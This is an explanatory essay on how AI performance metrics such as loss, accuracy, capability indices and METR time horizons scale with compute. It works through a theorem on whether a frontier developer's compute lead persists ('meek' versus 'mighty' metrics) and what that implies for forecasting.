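# How AI performance metrics depend on training and inference compute, and what this means for forecasting

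## Compute, performance metrics and the shapes that relate them

An AI model generally performs better when its developer uses more computing power, or compute, to train it, and often better still if it can use more compute on each task after training. Researchers measure this improvement with performance metrics, such as a benchmark score, a game rating or the length of task a model can finish. Forecasters extend the trend in a metric to estimate what later models will do, how far small developers will fall behind large ones, or what restricting chips would achieve. These forecasts all depend on the shape of the curve that relates the metric to compute, and that shape differs between metrics.

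Two well-known charts cover many of the same models but have very different shapes. The first, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots each model's time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. On a linear scale, the points stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. The second chart plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The best models' scores have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

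The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls these essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis, and the arithmetic bears this out. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's recent figure. So the charts agree about the past. But suppose someone asks whether next year's advance will be bigger than this year's. The index gives "the same again"; the time horizon gives "about seven times as big". Anyone who extrapolates has to know how much of the forecast comes from the models and how much from the choice of metric. (Whether either scale measures real amounts of ability is a further dispute.)

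### Compute and the three sources of its growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, researchers commonly approximate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, note that the approximation may fail for models that read very long inputs, because the number of operations then also grows with input length.

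Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to work on a task. It grows when the model reasons for longer, makes more attempts or searches among candidate answers. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference on every task. A curve fitted to performance against one kind of compute cannot be used to predict how performance changes with the other.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, then 10²⁴ operations with the new method count as 2 × 10²⁴ effective operations. Effective compute therefore grows in three ways: developers spend more money, better hardware provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms and data get more out of each operation.

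*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates yearly growth factors of about 3.0 for spending, 1.36 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms and data. Spending and hardware together multiply training compute by 4.1 a year, and all three multiply effective compute by about 11.4. A developer with a constant budget still gains from hardware, algorithms and data, which multiply its effective compute by about 3.8 a year. Epoch AI's estimates for spending and hardware are somewhat higher. It has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which fits its estimate that training compute grows fivefold. Over five years, training compute would grow about 1,200-fold at 4.1 a year and about 3,100-fold at 5 a year.

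The algorithmic factor is the roughest of the three. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so using a single multiplier for all developers is a simplification. Firms also keep some improvements secret, and a developer with a fixed budget may not get the full 2.8-fold gain.

### The metrics and their ranges

We use "performance metric" as Fogelson and colleagues do, to mean a score together with the curve that shows how it changes as compute grows. A benchmark has a shape only when its scores are plotted against another variable, such as compute.

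**Loss** is a language model's average error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. A lower loss means better predictions. Text is never fully predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds this minimum is called the reducible loss.

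**Accuracy** is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It ranges from 0 to 100%, though random guessing scores 25% on average on a test with four options per question.

**Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, so it too lies between 0 and 100%. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten then has a pass@10 of 65%. Pass@k is useful in practice only when something, such as a test suite, can identify a successful attempt.

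**Bradley–Terry strength** rates players so that a player with strength γ₁ beats a player with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). Doubling a player's strength therefore doubles their odds of beating any given opponent. Strength has a minimum of zero and no maximum. **Elo** is the same rating on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in strength, and it has no limit in either direction. The win rate against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%. A player ten times as strong as the opponent wins 91% of games, and a player a thousand times as strong wins 99.9%.

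**A capability index** summarizes a model's scores on many benchmarks as one number. The ECI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(θ − d)), where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is its steepness, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function. A statistical fit estimates θ, d and a jointly for all models and benchmarks. The index has no maximum, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, differences in points are meaningful but percentage differences aren't.

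**Time horizon** comes from a similar fit. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the time the humans took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a human. The 50% is an average over tasks on which the model's success rate varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on around a third of them and failed every time on another third. In principle the horizon can grow without limit, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the present tasks.

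The last two formulas explain the opening charts. METR's curve is σ(a(log h − log t)), where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. Here log h corresponds to θ in the index. If both fits track the same underlying progress, we would expect the index to rise linearly and the horizon to rise exponentially.

### Five families of curve

Most research on scaling fits power laws; 45 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed do so. On a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the metric by a fixed factor. With M for the metric and C for compute, the families are:

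- falling power law: M = E + A·C^(−α), where E is the floor
- rising power law: M = B·C^β
- log-linear curve: M = a + b·log C
- sigmoid: M = M_max / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m))), which starts flat, climbs fastest at log C = m and levels off at the ceiling M_max
- threshold: M is near zero below some level of compute C* and near its ceiling above it

Loss is the standard example of a falling power law. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β in 2022, where A/N^α reflects the limited size of the model and B/D^β the limited amount of data. If the developer divides compute optimally between size and data, the two terms shrink at the same rate and the formula becomes a power law in compute alone. A threshold is in practice a very steep sigmoid. Some researchers have reported abilities that appear this way as models grow, but others dispute the finding.

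The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in compute from a low, middle and high starting point. The exponent for loss, 0.154, follows from the estimate by Fogelson and colleagues that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The other constants are illustrative.

| Curve | 10²² → 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ → 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ → 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling power law (reducible loss, α = 0.154) | 1.00 → 0.70 | 0.49 → 0.35 | 0.24 → 0.17 |
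| Rising power law (minutes, β = 0.5) | 1 → 3.2 | 10 → 32 | 100 → 316 |
| Log-linear (index points, 10 per tenfold) | 100 → 110 | 120 → 130 | 140 → 150 |
| Sigmoid (accuracy, midpoint 10^24.5) | 0.7% → 4.7% | 27% → 73% | 95.3% → 99.3% |
| Threshold (accuracy, C* = 10^24.5) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. The same increase roughly triples the value on the rising power law, so the gains grow from about two minutes to more than three and a half hours. On the sigmoid, it adds 4 points, then 46, then 4 again.

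A forecaster who has seen only the first step of the sigmoid, where a tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy sevenfold, might expect every further tenfold increase to do the same. That forecaster would predict 34% accuracy at 10²⁴ operations, not far from the true 27%, but an impossible 238% at 10²⁵. The lower end of this sigmoid is very nearly a rising power law, so data from that end alone can hardly show where the ceiling is or whether there is one. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve (the standard sigmoid) to the growth of time horizons over the years: the data show no slowdown yet, so small differences between data points would produce wildly different ceilings.

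Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate. Only 13 of the 51 papers they reviewed involved training a model with more than two billion parameters.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic axis, so the shape of a curve depends on the axes used. The rising power law from the table, M = B·C^0.5, flattens when both axes are linear, because each extra operation adds less than the one before. It curves upward when only compute is on a logarithmic axis, and it is a straight line when both compute and the metric are on logarithmic axes. "Returns are diminishing" and "progress is exploding" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same points.

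A log-linear curve is straight when only the compute axis is logarithmic. A falling power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic, but only once the floor, E, is subtracted from the loss. Total loss flattens as it nears E, which is easy to mistake for a failure of the scaling law.

Logarithmic axes also make very large changes look orderly. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the straight line on METR's chart for 80% success runs from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. That is roughly twelve doublings, and on a linear axis the last one would take up half the height of the chart.

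Errors also affect the level and growth rate of a trend differently. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recomputed the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, yet the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Forecasters can therefore be more confident in the growth rate than in the level. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

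But equal ratios need not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

### Curves in compute and curves in calendar time

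Both opening charts show release dates, not compute, on the horizontal axis. Converting a curve in compute to a curve in time requires knowing how compute grew. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, then after t years C = C₀·g^t, and the rising power law becomes M = B·C₀^β·(g^β)^t, which is an exponential in time. The log-linear curve becomes M = a + b·log C₀ + (b·log g)·t, which is a straight line in time. When compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, a time axis is therefore equivalent to a logarithmic compute axis, and the two formulas reproduce the two opening charts.

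The slope in time then depends on both how the metric responds to compute and how fast compute grows. If β is again 0.5, the metric doubles about every 208 days when effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, as it does for a frontier developer whose spending keeps rising. With 3.8-fold growth, as for a fixed-budget developer, it doubles every 378 days, even though the relationship between the metric and compute is the same. Whether such a difference in pace leaves a lasting gap depends on the metric. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap closes in the long run and "mighty" if it does not.

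Growth rates change over time. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast recent trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of compute spending. The reasoning is that a developer can increase spending on a small budget item very quickly, but not for long.

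A metric's trend over time can also change while compute keeps growing at the same rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up, with much uncertainty, to the use of AI in the company's research. The change would appear as a steeper curve if the index were plotted against training compute, but much of it might not show in a plot against effective compute, because it would be counted as growth in effective compute.

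Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the trend for other models at 6 points a year. Part of the faster growth may therefore come from inference compute, which models use on each task and which measures of training compute don't include.

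## A theorem that sorts metrics by whether a compute lead lasts

A developer that triples its spending every year soon has thousands of times the compute of one with a constant budget, but its lead on a given metric can still shrink to nothing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) showed this for one metric, the loss, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of them, then worked out which other metrics behave the same way.

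### The gap in loss

The 2025 model has two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ operations. Every year, better hardware multiplies the effective compute of both by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, a combined factor of 3.92. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Gundlach and colleagues model the loss as L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155), where 1.7 is the floor. At 10²⁰ operations, the reducible loss is 0.85.

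Subtracting one developer's loss from the other's removes the floor and leaves a difference of two decaying exponentials:

gap after t years = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms in the brackets start at 1, so there is no gap at first. A gap opens because the frontier developer's term falls faster, but it must eventually shrink because both terms approach zero. The gap is 0.12 after one year, 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty.

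The gap peaks when the two terms are falling at the same speed. A term x^(−αt) falls at the speed α·log x·x^(−αt), where log is the natural logarithm. Setting the two speeds equal and solving for t gives

t* = log(log b / log a) / (α·log g)

with a = 3.92 for the fixed-budget developer, b = 14 for the frontier developer and g = 3.57 for the growth in spending. The numerator is 0.658 and the denominator 0.197, so the gap peaks after about 3.3 years, at 0.20. By then the frontier developer is spending 70 times as much as the other.

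The timing of the peak depends a good deal on the exponent α. With a 2020 estimate of 0.057, the formula gives 9.1 years (the paper rounds to "about 10"). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 on small models, which would put the peak at 5.6 years. They point out that the study behind the usual value of 0.154 used different text and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. So part of the uncertainty about the date comes from how researchers measure loss. Whatever the exponent, the height of the peak is 24% of the starting reducible loss.

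The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula either. It only determines the date of t = 0, which is when that budget paid for a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000, that was 2017. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and for a budget of that size the formula gives a peak in the early to mid 2020s.

Well after the peak, the frontier developer has almost no reducible loss left. The gap then nearly equals the fixed-budget developer's reducible loss, which halves every 3.3 years however much the frontier developer spends. Gundlach and colleagues' gap curve therefore hardly changed when they let the growth in spending stop after five years.

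The paper measures the size of a loss gap, such as 0.09, by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model is better. The observer sees the probability that each model gave to every token, and the number of tokens needed for a 5% risk of error is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty, so the models become harder to tell apart. But an average over all text can hide differences in specific abilities. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't.

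Loss is also not enough on its own because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to gain a large lead that this metric would miss.

### Meek and mighty metrics

The convergence in loss doesn't depend on the particular numbers 1070 and 0.155. To find what it does depend on, Fogelson and colleagues start with a broad class of curves. A *normal performance metric* is a function P(C) that is differentiable and never falls as compute C rises. (Loss falls, so they use its negative.) Let a and b now be any two yearly growth factors with b > a > 1. The metric is *meek* if

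P(C₀·b^t) − P(C₀·a^t) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such pair and every starting compute C₀. A normal metric that fails this test is *mighty*. Because the condition covers all growth factors, nobody needs an accurate estimate of a or b to classify a curve.

Meekness describes the difference in the developers' scores, not the delay in years. The fixed-budget developer takes λ = log b / log a times as long as the frontier developer to reach any given level of effective compute. With growth factors of a = 3.8 and b = 11.4, λ is 1.82, so the fixed-budget developer reaches the frontier's year-5 level in year 9.1 and its year-10 level in year 18.2. The delay grows from about four years to about eight on every metric. On a meek metric, the delay stops mattering because scores improve so little in later years.

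### Bounded metrics are meek

The first theorem covers every normal metric with an upper bound, such as accuracy, pass@k, win rate against a fixed opponent, or negative loss.

Let M be the lowest upper bound of P, and choose a tolerance, say one percentage point. Some level of compute must bring P within one point of M, since otherwise M − 1 would be a lower upper bound. P never falls, so it stays within one point of M at all higher levels. The fixed-budget developer's compute grows without limit, so it eventually passes that level, and by then the frontier developer has already passed it. From then on both scores lie between M − 1 and M, so they differ by at most one point. The same argument works for any positive tolerance, so the gap tends to zero.

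This result does not depend on the curve's shape below the bound. A sigmoid, a steep threshold and a slow power-law approach to the bound are all meek, although their gaps can change very differently over time. On a threshold metric, the gap can be 100 points for years and then disappear very quickly.

### Unbounded metrics and log log C

An unbounded metric can still be meek, because its curve can rise so slowly that the gap closes. By the second theorem, if the curve is well behaved, in a sense explained below, an unbounded normal metric is meek exactly when P(C)/log log C tends to zero, meaning that P(C) grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

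The function log log C grows extremely slowly. A developer using 10²⁴ operations would need about 10⁶⁵ to raise it by one.

Plotting P against u = log log C shows the reason for this particular function. The logarithm of compute is log C₀ + t·log a for the fixed-budget developer and log C₀ + t·log b for the frontier developer. After a long time C₀ hardly matters, and the ratio of these logarithms approaches λ. Taking logarithms again turns the ratio into a difference, so the distance between the two developers on the u axis approaches a constant, log λ, which is 0.60 for the growth factors above.

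The gap in the metric equals this distance times the average slope of P between the two developers. If the slope approaches zero, so does the gap. If the slope approaches a positive value s, the gap approaches s·log λ, and if the slope grows without bound, the gap does too.

The last step is to relate the slope to the size of P. This step uses the proof's extra condition, that the slope of P against u eventually only rises or only falls. The slope therefore has a limit, possibly infinite. By L'Hôpital's rule, P/u has the same limit, just as a car's average speed over a very long trip approaches the speed it finally settles at. So P/log log C tends to zero exactly when the slope does, and therefore exactly when the gap does.

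Without that condition the result can fail. For example, a metric can rise in smooth but steep steps of one point at u = 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with long flat stretches between them. This metric grows more slowly than log log C, but the frontier developer reaches each step first and leads by a full point until the other developer catches up. Each lead lasts longer than the one before. Because these leads keep recurring, the gap never settles at zero, so the metric is mighty.

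### If compute grows more slowly than exponentially

The third theorem replaces exponential growth with power-law growth, so the two developers' effective compute is C₀·t^p and C₀·t^q, with q > p > 0. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap tends to zero for all such p and q exactly when the metric is meek in the original sense.

The proof changes the time variable from t to s = log t. Then t^p = (e^p)^s, which grows exponentially in s with growth factor e^p. s goes to infinity as t does, so both versions of the condition describe the same limit.

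Power-law growth is much slower than exponential growth, however. A growth factor of 3.8 per year corresponds to a power of 1.34, and 11.4 to a power of 2.44. A gap that exponential growth would produce in 5 years takes e⁵, or about 148, years to appear under the corresponding power law, and one that would take 10 years takes about 22,000.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that their classification would still hold if compute grew as a power of time. This is right if both developers' effective compute grows that way. But some curves near the boundary change category if hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially for everyone and only the frontier developer's extra spending slows to a power of time, because the ratio of the two developers' compute then grows much more slowly than in the theorem. For example, the square root of log C is mighty by the original definition, but its gap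 closes in this case. Log-linear and power-law metrics keep a growing gap in both cases, so the exception hardly affects the metrics in common use.

### Five curves compared

The table shows the gap between two developers who both start at 10²⁴ operations, one whose effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year and one whose effective compute grows 11.4-fold. The sigmoid is the accuracy curve from the earlier table, with its midpoint at 10^24.5 operations.

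| Metric | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | Long-run gap | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid accuracy | 21 points | 0.002 points | almost 0 | 0 | meek |
| √(log log C) | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.098 | 0 | meek |
| log log C | 0.019 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.60 | mighty |
| log C | 1.1 | 11 | 110 | grows by 1.1 a year | mighty |
| Power law, (C/C₀)^0.5 | 1.4 | 190,000 | 8 × 10⁵² | grows exponentially | mighty |

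For log C, the gap is t·log b − t·log a, which is t times the logarithm of the yearly growth in spending. For the power law, it is b^(t/2) − a^(t/2), and the frontier developer's term soon becomes much larger than the other. Capability indices and Elo ratings are often close to log-linear in training compute, while time horizons and Bradley–Terry strengths are closer to power laws. Which measure suits a given ability is a separate question, and the answer can change which class applies.

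The metric in the second row, √(log log C), is meek by definition because its long-run gap is zero, since √(u + 0.60) − √u shrinks as u grows. But the gap rises for more than 400 years before it starts to fall, so the metric would look mighty to anyone who used it.

### Does everyone share in algorithmic progress?

The proof for bounded metrics relies on the fixed-budget developer's compute eventually passing every level. Its growth may slow, as the third theorem allows, but it must not level off. If hardware and algorithms both reached hard limits, the developer's compute would stop growing at some finite level, possibly leaving its performance well short of the metric's bound.

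When shared progress is slower, the gap also peaks later and at a higher level. Suppose that in the 2025 loss model the fixed-budget developer gains only from hardware, by a factor of 1.4 a year, while the frontier developer still gains by a factor of 14. The gap then peaks after 5.8 years instead of 3.3, at 65% of the starting reducible loss instead of 24%. After the peak, it takes 13 years to halve.

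Some evidence suggests that small developers do gain less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the more demanding 2.5. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend for notable models had reached in 2023, the combined gain from all the studied improvements since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The extrapolation to the larger scale is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

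Secrecy is a different obstacle. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of compute, shared progress and the individual developer. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, while some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Nearly all of the shared gain came between the first and second of the three periods they compared. They found no further gain in the third, though the margins of error don't rule one out.

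More recent statements from Anthropic also suggest that progress isn't fully shared. In *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

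A secret algorithm raises b and leaves a unchanged, which is the same mathematical effect as extra spending. Fogelson and colleagues treat improvements the same way if they help large training runs more than small ones. Neither secret algorithms nor these improvements change a metric's class as long as the fixed-budget developer keeps gaining from some source.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with the usual estimate of about threefold. If both developers gained at that rate, the loss gap would peak after 1.3 to 1.7 years. But a method that matches last year's best model with less compute won't necessarily improve this year's best model by the same factor. The estimate also depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used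 unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities. It is better evidence of how quickly developers catch up to existing capabilities than of the shared growth factor in the theorem.

### Can spending keep growing?

In the 2025 model, the developer that spent $1,000 in year 0 spends about $340 million in year 10 and $114 trillion in year 20, which is roughly the yearly output of the world economy. Spending therefore can't keep growing exponentially, and the practical question is when that growth will end.

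The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if these investments fail to bring in revenue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds it unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates even through 2030. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue a singularly important metric because it determines whether the compute gap can keep growing.

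A temporary period of spending growth can leave a permanent lead if the metric is log-linear or steeper. Suppose the frontier developer triples its spending every year for ten years and then holds it constant. Its compute then stays at 59,000 times that of the fixed-budget developer. On a bounded metric, the gap closes as before. On a log-linear metric that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the lead stays at 48 points. On a power law with exponent 0.5, the frontier developer's score stays 243 times as high, so the absolute gap keeps growing as both developers improve. Log log C is the only one of these metrics on which the gap would last if spending kept growing but shrinks toward zero once that growth ends.

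Scores on an unbounded scale can also converge if investment follows different rules. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers who invest to win more head-to-head comparisons. They prove that the gaps close if the returns to further investment fade to zero and developers who lag behind improve at least in proportion to their gap. The first condition is not enough on its own, because returns also diminish on a log C curve, where the table shows a gap that grows forever. The outcomes differ because the leaderboard model limits spending. No developer invests more in one period than a perfect win rate is worth, so the leader's improvements get smaller and smaller. A frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially can keep making equal improvements on a log-linear scale.

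### Is there one smooth, rising curve?

Real models do not fall on a smooth curve. Mertens and colleagues found that even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. More compute can also produce a worse model. Fogelson and colleagues answer that a developer can keep the better model, so they require only that the curve never falls. P(C) is then best read as the highest score achievable with a given amount of effective compute, and the difference between two actual models may be far from what the curve predicts.

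The assumption that the same curve holds forever is stronger. Gundlach and colleagues explain the convergence in loss by saying that models approach a fixed distribution, that of human text. They are unsure whether the result applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because such training changes what models learn as well as how well they learn it. If a new method raises a metric's ceiling every few years, and frontier developers get it first, each new method opens a new gap between them and other developers. The theorem would still be correct for each curve, but no curve would last long enough for its limit to matter.

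Some rewards, such as a contract that goes to the best model, don't fit the framework because they depend on how several developers rank rather than on any one developer's compute. On a meek metric, the frontier developer's lead may shrink to a thousandth of a point, but the developer would still win every such contract.

### A limit has no date

"Meek" and "mighty" describe what happens as time goes to infinity. The proof for bounded metrics shows that the gap eventually falls below one point, but predicting the year requires knowing the curve far beyond the present data, up to where it comes within one point of its bound. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may take a long time, and that a meek metric can look mighty until then.

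Observed gaps between models also cannot establish which class a metric belongs to. Raman and colleagues examined LM Arena, a leaderboard where people compare the answers of two models, and which uses Elo ratings, a scale with no upper limit. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. The gaps may have narrowed because the curve is flattening, or because trailing developers raised their budgets or learned from the leaders. These data don't show how two developers with steadily diverging compute would compare in the long run.

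A finite set of data can't prove whether a metric is bounded, because any curve that fits the data could level off just beyond the last point or keep rising. For example, if C is compute as a multiple of its starting value, log C and 1000·(1 − C^(−0.001)) reach 13.8 and 13.7 after a millionfold increase. Log C has no bound and is mighty, while the other curve can never exceed 1,000 and is meek. With the growth factors used in the table, the gap between the two developers after ten years is 11.0 on the mighty curve and 10.8 on the meek one. The gap on the meek curve keeps widening for another five centuries before it begins to close.

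## How one ability yields metrics of different shapes

Two metrics can fall into different classes even when a simple formula turns one into the other. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants as few errors as possible at each check. The second wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish reliably. Both metrics depend on how often the agent makes a mistake, but the first can't exceed 100%, so it is meek, while the second has no obvious limit.

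### From loss to accuracy

Fogelson and colleagues derive metrics of different shapes from the loss, extending an argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). The reducible loss falls with compute C as a power law, L = A·C^(−α). The constants used below, A = 1070 and α = 0.155, come from the 2025 loss model.

If the task has only one right answer, the floor is zero. Since loss is a negative log probability, the model then picks the right token with a probability of about e^(−L). A loss of 0.1, for example, means about 90%. An answer of T tokens is right only if every token is, so

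accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT) = exp(−A·T·C^(−α))

Accuracy plotted against log C follows a Gompertz curve, which is a lopsided S-curve. It rises fastest at an accuracy of 37%, where LT = 1, and approaches 100% more slowly than it rose from zero.

A longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. If T is ten times as large, L has to be a tenth as large for the same accuracy, which takes 10^(1/0.155), or about 2.8 million, times the compute.

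The curve is also very gradual. At its steepest it gains 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and going from 5% to 95% takes about 250 billion times as much compute. If scores on a benchmark rise faster than that, the loss on its answers must be falling faster than the average loss on text. This is quite possible, since the loss on a particular answer can behave differently from the average, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The derivation therefore explains the S-shape of benchmark curves better than it explains their steepness.

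### From accuracy to nines and task length

The error rate is ε = 1 − e^(−LT), which is close to LT when errors are rare. Halving the error therefore means halving the loss, and that takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, times the compute. (The slightly lower exponent of 0.154 gives the figure of 90 used earlier.)

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is

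log₁₀(1/ε) ≈ α·log₁₀ C − log₁₀(A·T)

which is log-linear in compute. One more nine takes about 2.8 million times the compute. At the growth rates used earlier, that is 6.1 years for the frontier developer and 11.1 years for the fixed-budget developer.

For task length, suppose a task has n steps, the model fails each with probability ε, and any failure ruins the whole. The model then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives

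n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

For q = 50%, the length is about 0.69/ε. Since ε falls as C^(−α), n grows as C^α, a rising power law.

The table follows one model family through all of these metrics. Each row has 10,000 times the compute of the row above.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Accuracy on ten-token answers | Nines | Answer length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 | 0.02% | 0.00 | 0.8 tokens |
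| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 13% | 0.06 | 3.4 tokens |
| 10²⁸ | 0.049 | 61% | 0.41 | 14 tokens |
| 10³² | 0.012 | 89% | 0.96 | 59 tokens |
| 10³⁶ | 0.0028 | 97% | 1.56 | 246 tokens |

From each row to the next, the loss falls by a factor of 4.2 and the length grows by the same factor. Accuracy rises by 13 points, then 48, 28 and 8. The gain in nines settles at 0.62 per row once errors are rare.

The calculated lengths are too short, since current models write correct answers far longer than a few tokens. They can do this because answers to clear questions are more predictable than average text, many wordings count as correct, and reinforcement learning improves results without lowering pretraining loss. The calculated growth is also too slow, with the frontier developer's task length doubling every 1.8 years, compared with METR's recent figure of 131 days.

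The derivation is more useful for comparing classes of metrics. Accuracy is meek, while nines and task length are mighty. After ten years the frontier developer leads by 0.74 nines, so its error rate is 5.5 times lower. If its error rate is 0.1%, the other developer's is 0.55%, and their accuracies differ by 0.45 percentage points.

### The loss floor and uneven questions

The number of nines and task length can grow without limit only if the error rate approaches zero. If 1% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key, a model that answers every question correctly still scores 99%. Its score stays at two nines, so the metric is bounded and therefore meek.

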